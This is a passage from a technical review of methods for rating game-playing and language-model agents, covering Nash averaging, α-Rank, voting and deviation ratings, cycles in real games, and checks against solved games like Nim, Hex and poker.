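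Balduzzi and colleagues prove a limited form of stability. If every estimated log-odds is within some margin of the truth, the team that looks unbeatable can lose by at most that margin on average. They call this property quite weak, because it limits the error in the team's overall performance but not in the weights or in the ratings of agents outside the team. A developer could check for this instability by resampling the games, recalculating the ratings and seeing which ones change a lot.

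Another option is to smooth the equilibrium by subtracting a penalty from each side's payoff. Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2026) do this in *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning*, where they rate agents such as language models separately for each prompt or type of task. Commonly, the penalty falls on teams that rely on only a few agents. With the penalty, the equilibrium is unique, and it moves by at most the change in the matrix divided by the strength of the penalty.

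With a penalty of half the sum of the squared weights, the middle checkpoint's rating falls only from −62 to −68 Elo points as the newest checkpoint's score rises from 49% to 51%. But copies regain some influence, because splitting weight between them reduces the penalty. In the duplicate example, copying C now lowers C's rating by about 19 points. That error is small compared with the 400-point error in the plain average, although a stronger penalty would make it larger.

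### Strategies missing from the archive

No weighting of past versions can account for a strategy that none of them plays. Suppose a run has produced only rock and paper, in a noisy version of the game where the better choice wins 90% of the time. The equilibrium consists entirely of paper, and rock is rated −382 Elo points. Adding scissors completes the cycle, and all three ratings become zero. Rock gains 382 points without changing, and no one could have predicted this from the earlier results.

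Nash averaging over an archive therefore still measures historical progress. It better summarizes how versions compare with what the run has already produced, but a rating of zero doesn't show how a version would perform against outside opponents. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that the method is only as good as its data and expect it to work best with a diverse set of agents. Checkpoints from a single run share most of their training history, so they are not a very diverse set. Adding outside programs can reveal more than reweighting the archive, as adding Zen did for the AlphaGo variants.

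Balduzzi and colleagues give two more limits of Nash averaging. The equilibrium determines which opponents matter, and a user may have good reasons to disagree. The method also assumes an adversary who always picks the most difficult opponents, which may be the wrong standard for some purposes.

Lanctot and colleagues found that both limits matter in practice when agents are rated on tasks rather than against each other. Balduzzi and colleagues had applied a version of Nash averaging to 20 agents and 54 Atari video games, with one side choosing agents and the other choosing games. Human players tied for first place, and Balduzzi and colleagues concluded that the benchmark contained too many games that suit AI agents. When Lanctot and colleagues ran the method on eight agents, the equilibrium used only four of the 54 games and produced a four-way tie. After they added a human and an agent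 that moves at random, the equilibrium again used four games, but only one was the same as before.

They also object that Nash averaging needs scores on a common scale. This isn't a problem for checkpoints, whose results are all win rates at the same game. But the equilibrium can discard just as much data. If the newest of 30 checkpoints beats all the others, each older one's rating depends only on its games against the newest, not on its games against the other 28.

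### α-Rank

*α-Rank* (Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2019) replaces the equilibrium with a model of evolution. The model starts with a population in which everyone uses the same agent. Occasionally one member switches to another agent at random. Members then copy each other, and successful agents are more likely to spread, until the new agent either dies out or takes over. A number called α controls how strongly results affect copying. The method calculates the chance of each takeover and scores each agent by the share of time the population spends using it in the long run.

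The scores depend on α, so Omidshafiei and colleagues recommend increasing it until the ranking stops changing. At that point, an agent almost never replaces one that beats it. *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information* (2019) explains that the scores then describe agents in groups that the population can't leave once it enters them. Such a group may be a single dominant agent or a cycle.

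α-Rank's main weakness is that large values of α remove information about the size of each win. In a version of rock, paper, scissors with unequal payoffs, the Nash equilibrium gives the three choices weights of 1/16, 5/8 and 5/16, but α-Rank with a large α gives each a third. A large α also doesn't fix the instability. The three checkpoints above would each get a rating of a third if the newest scored 49% against the oldest, but at 51% the newest would get a rating of 1 and the others 0. A smaller α would smooth the jump, but the ranking would then depend on which α the developer chose.

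Omidshafiei and colleagues tested α-Rank and Nash equilibrium on 56 snapshots from AlphaZero's chess training. The final snapshot came first with an α-Rank score of 0.39, and one from 93.9% of the way through training came second with 0.22. A snapshot from 86.4% of the way through came fifth, ahead of three later ones. When they repeated the analysis at successive points in training, both methods gave weight mainly to the latest snapshots, but some older ones dropped out and later reappeared.

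This is good evidence that AlphaZero's later versions were generally stronger than its earlier ones, at least against each other. The reappearances are harder to interpret. They could come from real cycles or from sampling error in matches between versions of nearly equal strength, since both methods are sensitive to narrow results.

### Ratings based on voting

Lanctot and colleagues treat evaluation as an election in which each task or game is a voter that ranks the agents. They favour a voting rule called maximal lotteries, which takes the margin of votes between each pair of agents, uses these margins as the payoffs of a two-player game, and finds the equilibrium. The agents with positive weight in that equilibrium win. To get a full ranking, Lanctot and colleagues remove the winners and repeat the process with the rest.

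On AgentBench, which tests language models on eight practical tasks, this process put GPT-4 alone on the top level and one model on each of the next five. The seventh level had two models, which shared the weight 56% to 44%. The levels show where models have a clear order and where a group has no clear winner, which a list of Elo ratings can't do.

When the votes come from tasks, the method's main weakness is that it ignores the size of score differences, so a task on which one agent narrowly leads counts as much as one on which it is far ahead. When the votes are games between checkpoints, the method is very close to Nash averaging, but it uses win margins instead of log-odds, so perfect scores stay finite. A checkpoint that beats every other one, however narrowly, still gets all the weight, so the jump in weight remains.

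Voting rules sometimes predict game results better than Elo. Lanctot and colleagues ranked players using about 28,000 human games of Diplomacy, a seven-player game of negotiation, and tested the rankings on 3,000 other games. The best predictor was the Copeland rule, which ranks players by how many opponents each one beats overall. Approval voting, which here counted top-two or top-three finishes, also did better than Elo, while another voting rule, Borda, did worse.

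### Deviation ratings

Nash averaging is limited to two sides with opposed interests. *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extends it to games with more players or partly shared interests, where Nash equilibria can be hard to compute and different equilibria can give different ratings. It uses a broader concept, the coarse correlated equilibrium, in which a coordinator draws a combination of choices for all the players, and no player would do better on average by committing in advance to one fixed choice. An agent's rating is a player's expected change in payoff from committing to that agent, so it is never above zero.

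Many such equilibria can exist. To select one, the method first minimizes the largest gain that any player could get from deviating and fixes the ratings that determine it. It then repeats this for the remaining agents until every agent has a rating. Marris and colleagues prove that the result is unique and that copies don't affect it.

These ratings often produce ties at the top. On LiveBench, a set of 18 language-model tasks, four models tied for first place, one each from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each was strong on a different task. Marris and colleagues consider a tie the right answer when no model is best at everything, but a tie doesn't help someone decide whether one model improves on another.

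Marris and colleagues show that in two-player games such as chess, deviation ratings are Nash averages shifted by a constant. Deviation ratings therefore add little to the analysis of a win-rate matrix of checkpoints, and they share the instability of Nash averaging.

Marris and colleagues tested whether the ratings help to improve a population of strategies. They started with eight random strategies per player and repeatedly replaced the lowest-rated quarter with new random ones. In a zero-sum game, selecting by plain averages and selecting by deviation ratings both moved the population closer to equilibrium. In a game where the players' interests partly overlapped, only deviation ratings did. The test was small and used random strategies instead of trained ones, but it suggests that plain averages can be an adequate guide in zero-sum games, the kind that self-play usually involves.

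### Equilibrium ratings for language models

Leaderboards for language models face a similar problem with redundant prompts. Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, treat evaluation as a game with three players. One chooses a prompt and scores higher when that prompt separates the models, while the other two each choose a model and compete to give the better answer. They rated 17 models on 500 prompts, then added copies of prompts on which Gemini 1.5 Pro did badly. Its Elo rank fell sharply once they added 250 copies, but it stayed first in the ratings based on the game's equilibrium even with 500.

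Gemini 1.5 Pro's first place means little because it also judged the answers, and Liu and colleagues warn that it may have favoured its own. The difference in stability is more convincing because both methods used the same judgments. Liu and colleagues' method also needs a judgment for every pair of models on every prompt, which they expect to become difficult beyond tens of models and tens of thousands of prompts.

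An equilibrium can also hide weaknesses with particular groups of users. Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, applied maximal lotteries to votes from LMArena, a site where people compare models' answers. The lottery gave all its weight to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did noticeably worse with prompts in some languages. They propose instead to maximize the worst result across groups, and doing so spread the weight over four models. They also prove that adding weaker versions of a model, such as its old checkpoints, leaves the weights of the other models unchanged.

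Bradley-Terry ratings remain in use, partly because they work with incomplete data. *TextCraft* (2026), a strategy game for language models, ranks them from ten rounds of a Swiss tournament, a format in which players face only some of the others. Its 900 games, with 100 per model, imply 18 entrants, so at least 63 of the 153 possible pairings were never played. Equilibrium methods would need guesses for the missing results. A laboratory with its own archive of checkpoints can instead play any missing matches between them.

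Liu and colleagues also found that, in one form of their ratings, three models tied for first place and each gained most from comparisons with models from its own family. They speculate that developers choose which models to release partly by how well they compare with the developer's own earlier or smaller models. If so, a released model's wins over its predecessors would overstate its advantage over other opponents.

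## How much real games cycle

All these ratings summarize matches that a developer has already run, and the chance that an untested strategy would overturn them depends on the game. The strongest general case for trusting wins against past versions comes from *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020), which argues that the games people enjoy have few cycles among their best strategies. If that is right, a strong system that keeps beating its past versions is probably improving.

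### The spinning top

A game's strategies can be drawn as a shape, with the weakest at the bottom and the strongest at the top. The width at each height shows how many strategies of about that strength beat one another in cycles. Czarnecki and colleagues hypothesize that the shape resembles a spinning top, wide in the middle and narrow at both ends. They call games with this shape games of skill.

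Czarnecki and colleagues argue that for a game to keep people playing, practice has to help, so better players must usually beat worse ones. An interesting game also allows many styles with different weaknesses, so players of similar skill can beat one another in cycles. They expect style to matter less as players improve. They also expect little cycling among the weakest strategies, because few strategies lose to everything.

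Czarnecki and colleagues prove that long games can contain enormous cycles by constructing an artificial set of strategies. Each strategy uses its early moves to signal an identification number. Once both players have identified each other, they consult a shared table of who should win, and the designated loser gives up. The table can contain any pattern of wins and losses. In Go, a player can encode about 1,000 bits in the order in which it fills half the board with stones, which is enough for a cycle of 2^1000 strategies. Tic-tac-toe has room for a cycle of 47 strategies. These strategies are weak because they spend most of the game signalling, so the paper places them in the middle of its spinning top, between the weakest and strongest strategies.

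### Layers and clusters

Czarnecki and colleagues first describe an idealized game to explain how training can get past so many cycles. The game's strategies fall into layers, and each strategy beats every strategy in the layers below it, so cycles occur only within a layer. The layers get larger and then smaller from top to bottom.

Suppose a game has one master strategy that beats everything, three middling styles that beat one another like rock, paper and scissors, and one beginner strategy that loses to everything. A self-play system that only has to beat its latest version can cycle through the three middling styles forever. But if it has to beat all three at once, only the master strategy will work, because none of the three can beat itself.

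The same reasoning applies to any layer. If a population of opponents contains a whole layer, a new strategy that beats every member must come from a higher one. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that a population will reach the top if it keeps replacing its members with strategies that beat all the current ones, provided it is at least as large as the widest layer it has to pass through. A high average win rate isn't enough, because a version that wins 90% of its games against an archive but usually loses to one member could still be in the same layer as that member.

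Real games rarely have such tidy layers, so Czarnecki and colleagues use a looser grouping called Nash clustering. They compute the Nash equilibrium of the whole pool, put every strategy with positive weight in the first cluster, and repeat the process with the remaining strategies. They use the number of strategies in each cluster to measure how much the game cycles at that level of strength. A member of a higher cluster may lose to a member of a lower one, but the higher cluster as a whole never does worse when each side plays its best mix of members.

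The argument about populations still holds. A cluster's equilibrium mixture doesn't lose on average to any strategy that was still in the pool when the cluster formed. A new strategy that beats every member of the cluster also beats the mixture, so it must belong to a higher cluster.

This guarantee holds only for clusters computed from all the strategies in the game. If an archive lacked scissors, for example, rock and paper would fall into separate clusters.

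### Small board games and StarCraft

Czarnecki and colleagues looked for the spinning top in StarCraft II and eight small board games. The board games were tic-tac-toe, a variant in which completing a line loses, Connect Four, 3×3 Hex, and Go and Quoridor, each on 3×3 and 4×4 boards.

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* uses a sample of strategies for each board game, because even tic-tac-toe has about 10^567 that behave differently. Standard search programs generated 2,000 strategies per game. Some looked up to nine moves ahead, some searched equally far but tried to lose, and others judged moves by running 10, 100 or 1,000 simulations. Each setting was run with 50 random seeds to vary the play. Removing duplicates left about 1,000 strategies per game, and each pair played twice, with each strategy going first once.

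In all nine games, the clusters were largest at middling strength and shrank toward both ends. In Colonel Blotto with ten troops and five battlefields, by contrast, the clusters kept growing with strength, because better play requires mixing more arrangements of troops. A three-card version of poker showed a similar pattern, so the hypothesis may not extend to all games with hidden information. Czarnecki and colleagues also included two artificial extremes, a disc game that consists entirely of cycles and a purely transitive game with results generated from Elo ratings.

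They then simulated training on the tables of results. A population started with the weakest strategies and repeatedly replaced its oldest member with the weakest strategy that beat the current population on average. Small populations cycled. Populations above a critical size reached the best strategies in almost all the real games. A single opponent was enough in the transitive game, but no population size was enough in the disc game. These simulations only selected strategies from a table, so no system learned to play.

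The spinning-top shape is weaker evidence than it looks, because the choice of strategies can produce it. Czarnecki and colleagues also built a random game in which each player has a normally distributed skill and each pairing gets its own random bonus. The bonuses are just as large for strong players as for middling ones, yet the game has the same shape. The middle has more cycles because it has more players, and therefore more closely matched pairs whose result a bonus can reverse. So a narrow tip may mean only that the sample contains few strong strategies.

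The StarCraft result has a related problem because its 900 agents came from AlphaStar's training, which trained new agents to beat earlier ones. The earliest agents lost to nearly all the others, which made the bottom of the shape narrow. Czarnecki and colleagues caution that the shape describes these agents and not necessarily StarCraft itself.

"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" includes one check that avoids sampling. For tic-tac-toe, the paper calculates how long a cycle its signalling method guarantees if players must also search a certain number of moves ahead. The guaranteed length falls rapidly as the search gets deeper. Because this length is a lower bound, the result shows that one way of building cycles stops working among stronger players, but other ways may remain.

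### Human chess and Xiangqi

Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, looked for the same shape in games between people. They collected over a billion records from two chess sites, Lichess and the Free Internet Chess Server, and sampled 120,000 Lichess games for each month. They divided players into narrow bands by Elo rating and treated each band as a single strategy. To compare two bands, they averaged one band's scores in the sampled games between them, giving both colours equal weight.

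The size of the Nash clusters and the number of three-way cycles peaked at ratings between about 1300 and 1700. Most players are also in that range, and Sanjaya and colleagues suggest that many get stuck there because they meet so many counter-strategies. In simulated training on the table of bands, populations of 50 or more reached the top, which fits the finding that clusters were never much larger than 50. Developers can't use that figure to decide how many checkpoints to keep, because it is a count of rating bands, not trained opponents.

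A rating band averages the styles of many people, so if every band contains the same mix of styles, cycles between the styles disappear from the data. Sampling error can have the opposite effect, making cycles appear where none exist. If two bands are ten points apart, Elo predicts a score of 51.4% for the higher one, and it takes about 5,000 games to distinguish that reliably from 50%. When Czarnecki and colleagues added random noise to their purely transitive game, its clusters grew significantly.

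The method also tends to make the top and bottom look narrow. Where the sample had no games between two bands, Sanjaya and colleagues filled the gap with the score that Elo predicts. Bands compared only by these predictions can't form a cycle, and gaps are most likely at the extremes, where there are few players.

The evidence from Xiangqi, or Chinese chess, has the same weaknesses and much less data. *JiangJun* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) applied the rating-band method to just over 10,000 games between people and again found the most cycles at middle ratings. Even with only 30 bands, there would be about 23 games for each pair of bands, giving each win rate a margin of error of about 20 percentage points.

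Li and colleagues also report a cycle among three checkpoints of an AlphaZero-style Xiangqi program. The first beat the second 62% of the time, the second beat the third 54% of the time, and the third beat the first 63% of the time. (They write that the second beat the first in the last pairing, which must be a slip because it contradicts the 62%.) Each pair played at least 100 games. If the matches were about that long, a player would score 54% or better against an equal opponent about a quarter of the time. If the second checkpoint's narrow win over the third was due to chance, the third could be the best of the three and the second the worst.

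They then trained opponents to exploit two programs. These opponents won 25.5% of their games against the AlphaZero-style program and 8.4% against JiangJun, which trains against an equilibrium mixture of its past versions. A best response would score at least 50%, counting draws as half a win, since it could copy the program it faces. Unless most of the games were draws, these opponents were far from best responses, and their win rates may greatly understate how exploitable both programs are.

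Bertrand and colleagues provide better evidence about strong chess players because they compared individuals. They fitted disc ratings, which give each player two numbers, to 4.7 million games among more than 40,000 highly rated Lichess players. When they kept only pairs with more than 80 games against each other, the fitted ratings were fully transitive. In StarCraft II tournaments, the ratings were less transitive, even for pairs with more than 200 games. These ratings capture only the largest pattern in the results, so smaller cycles may remain in both games. Still, the chess result supports the claim that strong human players seldom form large cycles.

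### Cycles that nobody has found yet

An archive can also have few cycles because its members are similar. *The Almost Sure Evolution of Hierarchy Among Similar Competitors* (Cebra and Strang, 2024) describes each player by a list of traits, such as its program's parameters, and assumes that small changes in traits have small effects on results. For very similar players, the advantage of one over another is then close to a difference between two ratings, which is transitive and can't produce cycles. The cyclic part of the advantage comes from interactions between the players' traits, and it shrinks faster than the transitive part as the players become more alike. Halving the spread of traits typically cuts the squared size of the transitive part to a quarter and the squared size of the cyclic part to a sixteenth.

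In one simulation, the results were entirely cyclic at first. Selection then made the players more alike, and the cyclic share fell to 6% even though the game's rules never changed. Neighbouring checkpoints are alike for a similar reason, so a win-rate matrix with few cycles may reflect their similarity and be weak evidence of how cyclic the game itself is.

The theory doesn't apply if a small change in a program can completely change its results. It also fails when a population settles around an equilibrium where no small change in traits gives an advantage. Rating differences then shrink as quickly as the cyclic part, so cycles can persist however similar the players become. This can happen among strong players, where the spinning-top hypothesis predicts few cycles.

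Strong strategies can also form cycles. For example, three copies of a top chess program could each play a different rare but sound opening, with the first programmed to resign against the second's opening, the second against the third's, and the third against the first's. Each copy would still beat almost every other opponent, but the three would form a perfect cycle. This example is contrived, but a trained program can have a similar weakness by accident if it badly misplays some rare kind of position.

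Cebra and Strang note that people considered Go highly transitive until researchers found programs that beat superhuman ones but lose to amateurs. One such program can merge what looked like many strict layers of skill into one, because a cycle can't extend across two layers. The superhuman program and the amateurs it beats must therefore be in the same layer, along with everyone who loses to the superhuman program and beats those amateurs.

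### What a developer would need to know

In a layered game, a version that beats a past version can't be in a lower layer than it. To conclude that the new version is in a higher layer, a developer needs to know how many strategies the old version's layer contains and whether the archive includes them all. Thirty checkpoints might cover a layer of 20 strategies, but not if most are near-copies of each other.

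In full-size Go, all 2^1000 strategies in the artificial cycle belong to a single layer, so no archive could cover that layer. Czarnecki and colleagues suggest that developers avoid the widest layers by starting above them. Search, imitation of human games and a suitable network design all exclude many weak strategies, so the system needs fewer opponents to keep improving. This plausibly explains why simple self-play has worked well in board games, but a developer can't use it to work out how high a particular system started or how wide its current layer is.

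Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge that there is no simple way to find the size of the widest layer without searching the entire game tree, and anyone who could do that could solve the game directly. A developer can still tell that the archive doesn't yet cover the strategies that matter at the top level if adding new kinds of opponents keeps enlarging the top cluster. A cluster that stops growing is encouraging only to the extent that the new opponents were really different.

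## Tests in games where the best move is known

For some games, mathematicians or exhaustive computer searches have found the best move in every position. A developer can then compare how often a system plays correctly with its rating from games against its past versions. Discovering a new strategy cannot change which moves are correct, because the solution already accounts for every possible opponent.

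### Nim

Zhou and Riis (2022) made this comparison in *Impartial Games*, using an AlphaZero-style program that learned Nim. In Nim, players take turns removing any number of counters from a single heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Zhou and Riis used boards with five, six and seven heaps, where successive heaps start with 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 counters and so on.

Nim has had a simple winning rule since 1901, based on the heap sizes written in binary, one above another. If every column has an even number of ones, the player to move will lose against correct play. Otherwise that player can win by making the number of ones in every column even. On the five-heap board, the only winning first move is to take the whole heap of nine.

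After each round of training, the new version played all its stored predecessors, and the results updated its Elo rating. Zhou and Riis also used the rule to check whether the network's value estimate identified the winning side and whether its preferred move was a winning one.

| Heaps | Possible positions | Rating against predecessors | Accuracy at judging who is winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | Rose quickly | Reached 90% |
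| 6 | 46,080 | Rose more slowly | Passed 60% |
| 7 | 645,120 | Levelled off after about 420 iterations | Stayed near 50% |

A network could match the 90% by calling every five-heap position a win, since by the winning rule exactly 90% of them are wins for the player to move. On the larger boards, that answer would be right about 93% of the time. Unless Zhou and Riis balanced their samples of 10,000 positions between wins and losses, both of the larger networks did much worse than they would have by always answering "win".

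The choice of moves is a better test. The network's preferred move on five heaps was a winning move much more often than a random move would be, but on seven heaps it was hardly better than random. The seven-heap board has three winning first moves, but the network gave nearly equal probability to every legal move. Searching four million continuations didn't help it find a winning move.

Zhou and Riis blame the network's difficulty with parity (whether a count is odd or even). Hiding even one heap can remove all information about who is winning, whereas part of a chess or Go board still gives some indication. Two further experiments support this explanation. When Zhou and Riis replaced the network with lookup tables that store each position separately, the program chose winning moves about twice as often in games with five heaps. They also changed the rules so that each player owned certain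 heaps, which removes parity from the winning strategy. The original network then learned to play correctly within ten training iterations.

The seven-heap program's rating rose for a while, even though its judgement stayed near chance. Zhou and Riis suggest that the network memorized positions that came up often in self-play. That can be enough to beat earlier versions that have memorized even fewer.

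A developer who saw the rating stall would have reason to suspect a problem, but a rating also levels off when a system reaches perfect play. Without the winning rule, the developer would need other evidence to tell which had happened. The six-heap rating kept rising, so a developer would have had less reason to suspect a problem there.

### Champions and experts

Zhou and Riis distinguish two levels of mastery. A champion gets the best possible result against any opponent from the game's usual starting position. An expert finds the best move in any legal position. A champion can be ignorant of large parts of the game if it can steer play away from them.

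One example is a Nim board with one heap of two counters and 100 heaps of one. If the first player takes the entire heap of two, every later move removes one heap of one, so the first player wins whatever either side does. A program can therefore become a champion by memorizing one move. An expert would also have to know what to do when the heap of two remains and some of the others are gone, where the right move depends on whether the number of single counters left is odd or even.

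The trained five-heap program had a similar gap. It gave 97.9% probability to the correct first move. But suppose an opponent starts by taking two counters from the heap of seven, which leaves heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9. The only winning reply is to take seven counters from the heap of nine. The program gave 97.4% probability to taking eight, which loses, and it still missed the right move after searching four million continuations. Past versions that have learned the correct first move never create this position, so playing against them won't expose the mistake.

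Zhou and Riis call the Elo rating a champion measure. They define a champion as a player that succeeds against any opponent, but a rating against predecessors measures success only against those predecessors. The seven-heap program's rating had risen earlier, but the program couldn't find a winning first move, so it hadn't reached champion level.

*AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) compares AlphaZero's moves in Connect Four with those of a program that has solved the game. AlphaZero matched the solver on 78.5% of moves in full games but only 58.9% in a separate sample of positions, which its own games may rarely reach. Extra training on the solver's preferred moves raised these figures to 84.9% and 76.8%.

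Such percentages also depend on what counts as a mistake. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026) uses a Connect Four solver that distinguishes between moves with the same final result, so a player can make a mistake by this standard without ever giving away a win.

### Hex

Ratings measured progress much better in Hex, where two players place pieces on a diamond-shaped board and each tries to connect two opposite sides. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 AlphaZero-style models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. The existing program MoHex plays perfectly on these boards, so Jones could set perfect play at zero Elo. On this scale, a model rated −50 would be expected to score about 43% against a perfect player.

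Jones saved about 2,800 snapshots during training and had them play one another, with 1,024 games per pairing and about 700 million games in total. As training used more computing power, ratings rose from the level of random play and then levelled off, roughly in an S-shape. In the steep part of the curve, ten times as much computing added about 500 rating points. Jones found no sudden jumps in ratings on any board size, having wondered whether they would occur when a model discovered some key idea.

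The best models matched MoHex over 128 games, but the margin of error was about nine percentage points, so the test could miss a deficit of 50 Elo points. Only the top models played MoHex, so the distance between weaker models and perfect play is estimated from games among the snapshots. That estimate relies on Elo's assumption that results are transitive, as Jones acknowledges.

Matching MoHex is also evidence of champion play, but not of expert play. The first player can always win from an empty Hex board, and Jones gave each side the first move in half the games. A model that scores 50% against a perfect player therefore wins the games it starts and loses the others. The result doesn't show how well the model plays in positions that the two programs rarely reach.

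The Hex and Nim results suggest that a rising rating is informative when the network can learn what makes a position good. The rating curve alone doesn't show whether the network can do this. Jones's S-curves also flattened out, and it took the comparison with MoHex to show that the best models had stopped near perfect play.

### Tic-tac-toe with a language model

In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to choose moves in tic-tac-toe and compared its rating with the quality of its moves. The model learned from rewards for matching the best moves found by an exhaustive search, not through self-play. The trained and untrained versions then played complete games in a pool that also included much larger models.

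The trained version had an Elo rating of 1525, against 1287 for the untrained one. This difference implies that the trained version would score about 80% against the untrained one, but much of that advantage could come from learning to make legal moves. The untrained version forfeited 121 of its 160 games by giving an illegal or unreadable move, while the trained version never forfeited. In the games the trained version completed, 77% of its moves were optimal. Nagar and Tan couldn't measure the quality of the untrained version's play because it finished so few games.

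The 77% should also be compared with the score for random play. In positions with at least five legal moves, a random choice is a best move 39% of the time, while the trained model found one 64% of the time. With one or two legal moves left, the rates were 76% for random choice and 83% for the model. The model had learned something about good play, but in many of the easier positions even a random move is likely to be a best one.

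A tic-tac-toe player that chooses correctly on 77% of its moves can still lose often. If its mistakes were independent, it would make four moves without an error in only about 35% of games. The trained model lost 84 of its 154 games, all to stronger models, although perfect play never loses. It also drew all 16 games against one of the larger models.

A further test showed that the model was far from expert play. Rotating or reflecting a tic-tac-toe board doesn't change the problem, so a player who understands the position should choose the corresponding square. The trained model did so for only about 57% of pairs of equivalent boards. Nagar and Tan caution that the Elo ratings depend on the order of the games, so the gap between the two versions is more informative than either rating.

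### Exploitability in small poker games

Poker rarely has a single best move, because a player who always acts the same way with the same cards becomes predictable. The equivalent test is exploitability, which researchers can calculate exactly in tiny versions of the game, such as Kuhn poker (three cards) and Leduc poker (six cards).

Exploitability does fall in some self-play runs. *Student of Games* (2021), which combines self-play with a search method designed for hidden information, reports that exploitability drops fairly quickly in Leduc poker as training continues. The paper notes that standard self-play learning does not guarantee such a drop.

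*GARIP* (2026) found large differences between several training methods in the exploitability of the average strategy over a training run. In Kuhn poker, simple self-play ended at 0.373. Fictitious play, which trains each new version against the average of all earlier ones, reached 0.043, and the paper's own method, which pulls each version towards a running average of past play, reached 0.076. Simple self-play also remained exploitable in Leduc poker, at 0.741, and in rock, paper, scissors it circled the equilibrium without converging on it.

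Few studies track both exploitability and wins over past versions. A simpler check is to play the program against a computed near-equilibrium strategy. In *A Gold-Standard Study of What Makes a Lightweight Game-Playing Agent Strong* (2026), a self-play learner lost an average of 0.085 per game to such a strategy in Leduc poker, where a random player loses about 0.78. This suggests strong play, but such results can greatly understate a weakness because an equilibrium strategy is designed to avoid being exploited rather than to exploit a particular opponent's mistakes.

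Timbers and colleagues trained a Leduc poker agent that lost to a near-equilibrium strategy by 0.72 per game. They then trained opponents to exploit the agent in each seat, and the two gains totaled 4.46, or about 2.2 per seat on average. The agent was therefore about three times as vulnerable as its loss to the near-equilibrium player suggested. Tying with a perfect player also means less in poker than in Hex because, as *DeepStack* (2017) points out, an equilibrium player can tie with a very exploitable one.

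The best evidence that match results and exploitability can agree comes from larger games. In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) calculated exact exploitability in five games with hidden information, including Liar's Dice and versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex in which players can't see each other's moves. They compared seven training methods over 7,000 runs. The methods that produced the least exploitable players also generally matched or beat the others in direct play.

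Rudolph and colleagues still consider direct play unsatisfactory as a measure, because cycles make its results hard to interpret. They also compared different training methods, some of which performed very badly. Successive checkpoints of one system are usually much closer in strength, so a cycle or a specialized counter could more easily change their ranking.

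## Experiments with archives and populations of opponents

Most games that interest developers have no known solution to check a system's moves against. Researchers who evolved robots to chase and flee from each other ran into this problem in the 1990s. They found ways to measure progress using old opponents, and tried to increase it by training against them. DeepMind later trained its StarCraft program against old opponents too. Several of these experiments also matched systems from separate training runs against each other, which shows whether a better record against past versions goes with better play against unfamiliar opponents.

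### A cycle between predators and prey

Nolfi and Floreano (1998), in *Co-evolving predator and prey robots*, simulated two small wheeled robots in an arena 47 centimetres square. The predator had a camera. The prey could sense a predator only within three or four centimetres, and not from every side, but it could drive twice as fast. The predator won if it touched the prey within 500 time steps; otherwise the prey won.

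Each species started as 100 neural networks with random settings. In every generation, each network played the best opponents from the previous ten generations, and the 20 most successful each produced five slightly altered copies. Nolfi and Floreano ran the experiment ten times, for 100 generations each time. They then tested the best robot of each generation against the best opponents of all 100 generations. On average over the ten runs, late robots scored no better than early ones.

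The two species were going around a cycle of four strategies:

- A predator that chases catches prey that hides by a wall.
- Prey that keeps moving fast outruns a predator that chases.
- A predator that waits for its moment catches prey that keeps moving.
- Prey that hides is safe from a predator that waits.

In the best of the ten runs, the prey took up fast movement in generation 21, gave it up 15 generations later, and rediscovered it in generation 58 and again in generation 98. Each switch probably helped against the current opponents. Playing against the champions of the last ten generations didn't prevent the cycle, probably because a strategy could go unused for longer than that.

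### Charts of progress and what they miss

In 1995, Cliff and Miller introduced a plot known as CIAO, for "current individual against ancestral opponents". It shows how the best individual of each generation performs against the best opponent from every earlier generation. With generations along both axes, the results fill a triangle. If progress is steady, later individuals beat all the earlier opponents and the triangle is a single colour. Stripes of another colour show when an ability disappeared and whether it came back. The plot includes only past opponents, so it can't show how an individual would do against new ones.

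Nolfi and Floreano's test, which they call a master tournament, pits robots from each generation against opponents from every generation, including later ones. A robot can't have adapted to opponents that came after it, so beating them is some evidence of global progress. But those opponents descend from ones the robot trained against and may share their habits.

A full square also takes a lot of computation, since 500 generations require 250,000 contests. Miconi and Channon's *Analysing co-evolution among artificial 3D creatures* used only every tenth generation, which cut the number of contests by a factor of 100 and made long-term patterns easier to see. The simulated creatures, built from jointed blocks, competed to be closer to a cube when time ran out.

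In one run, around generation 110, a population produced a champion that beat every opposing champion in the sample, past and future. It was soon replaced by a creature that did better against the current opponent. The opposing population then evolved a counter to the newcomer that the old champion would have beaten. Selection depended only on the score against the latest opponent, so the population lost its better all-round player.

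The other run they describe broke down differently. A new kind of creature appeared in one population around generation 250 and beat the other population's champion. The other population then made whichever of its creatures lost least badly to the new one its champion, and this replacement was weak against a wide range of opponents.

Stanley and Miikkulainen (2004), in *Competitive Coevolution through Evolutionary Complexification*, object that a master tournament only counts wins. A player that beats 499 of 500 opponents ranks above one that beats 498, even if the second beats the first. Their alternative, the dominance tournament, keeps a list that starts with the first generation's champion. A later champion joins only if it beats everyone already on the list. This takes far fewer games than a master tournament.

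In the rock, paper, scissors run, rock and paper would join the list, but scissors would not, because it loses to rock. The list would stop at two levels, while a chained rating would keep climbing. But paper would stay at the top, and the list would not show that scissors beats it.

The number of levels is also a poor measure of strength. Stanley and Miikkulainen evolved robots that collect food for energy and then try to collide with their opponent. When they collide, the robot with more energy wins. They compared five ways of evolving the robots' neural networks. To measure strength, they played the top strategy from each run against the dominance lists from the runs with growing networks, and recorded the highest level it could beat in each list.

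| Networks | Average number of dominance levels | Share of the lists beaten |
|---|---|---|
| Growing (evolution adds structure) | 15.2 | 91.4% |
| Fixed, with the structure of the best grown network | 14.0 | 82.4% |
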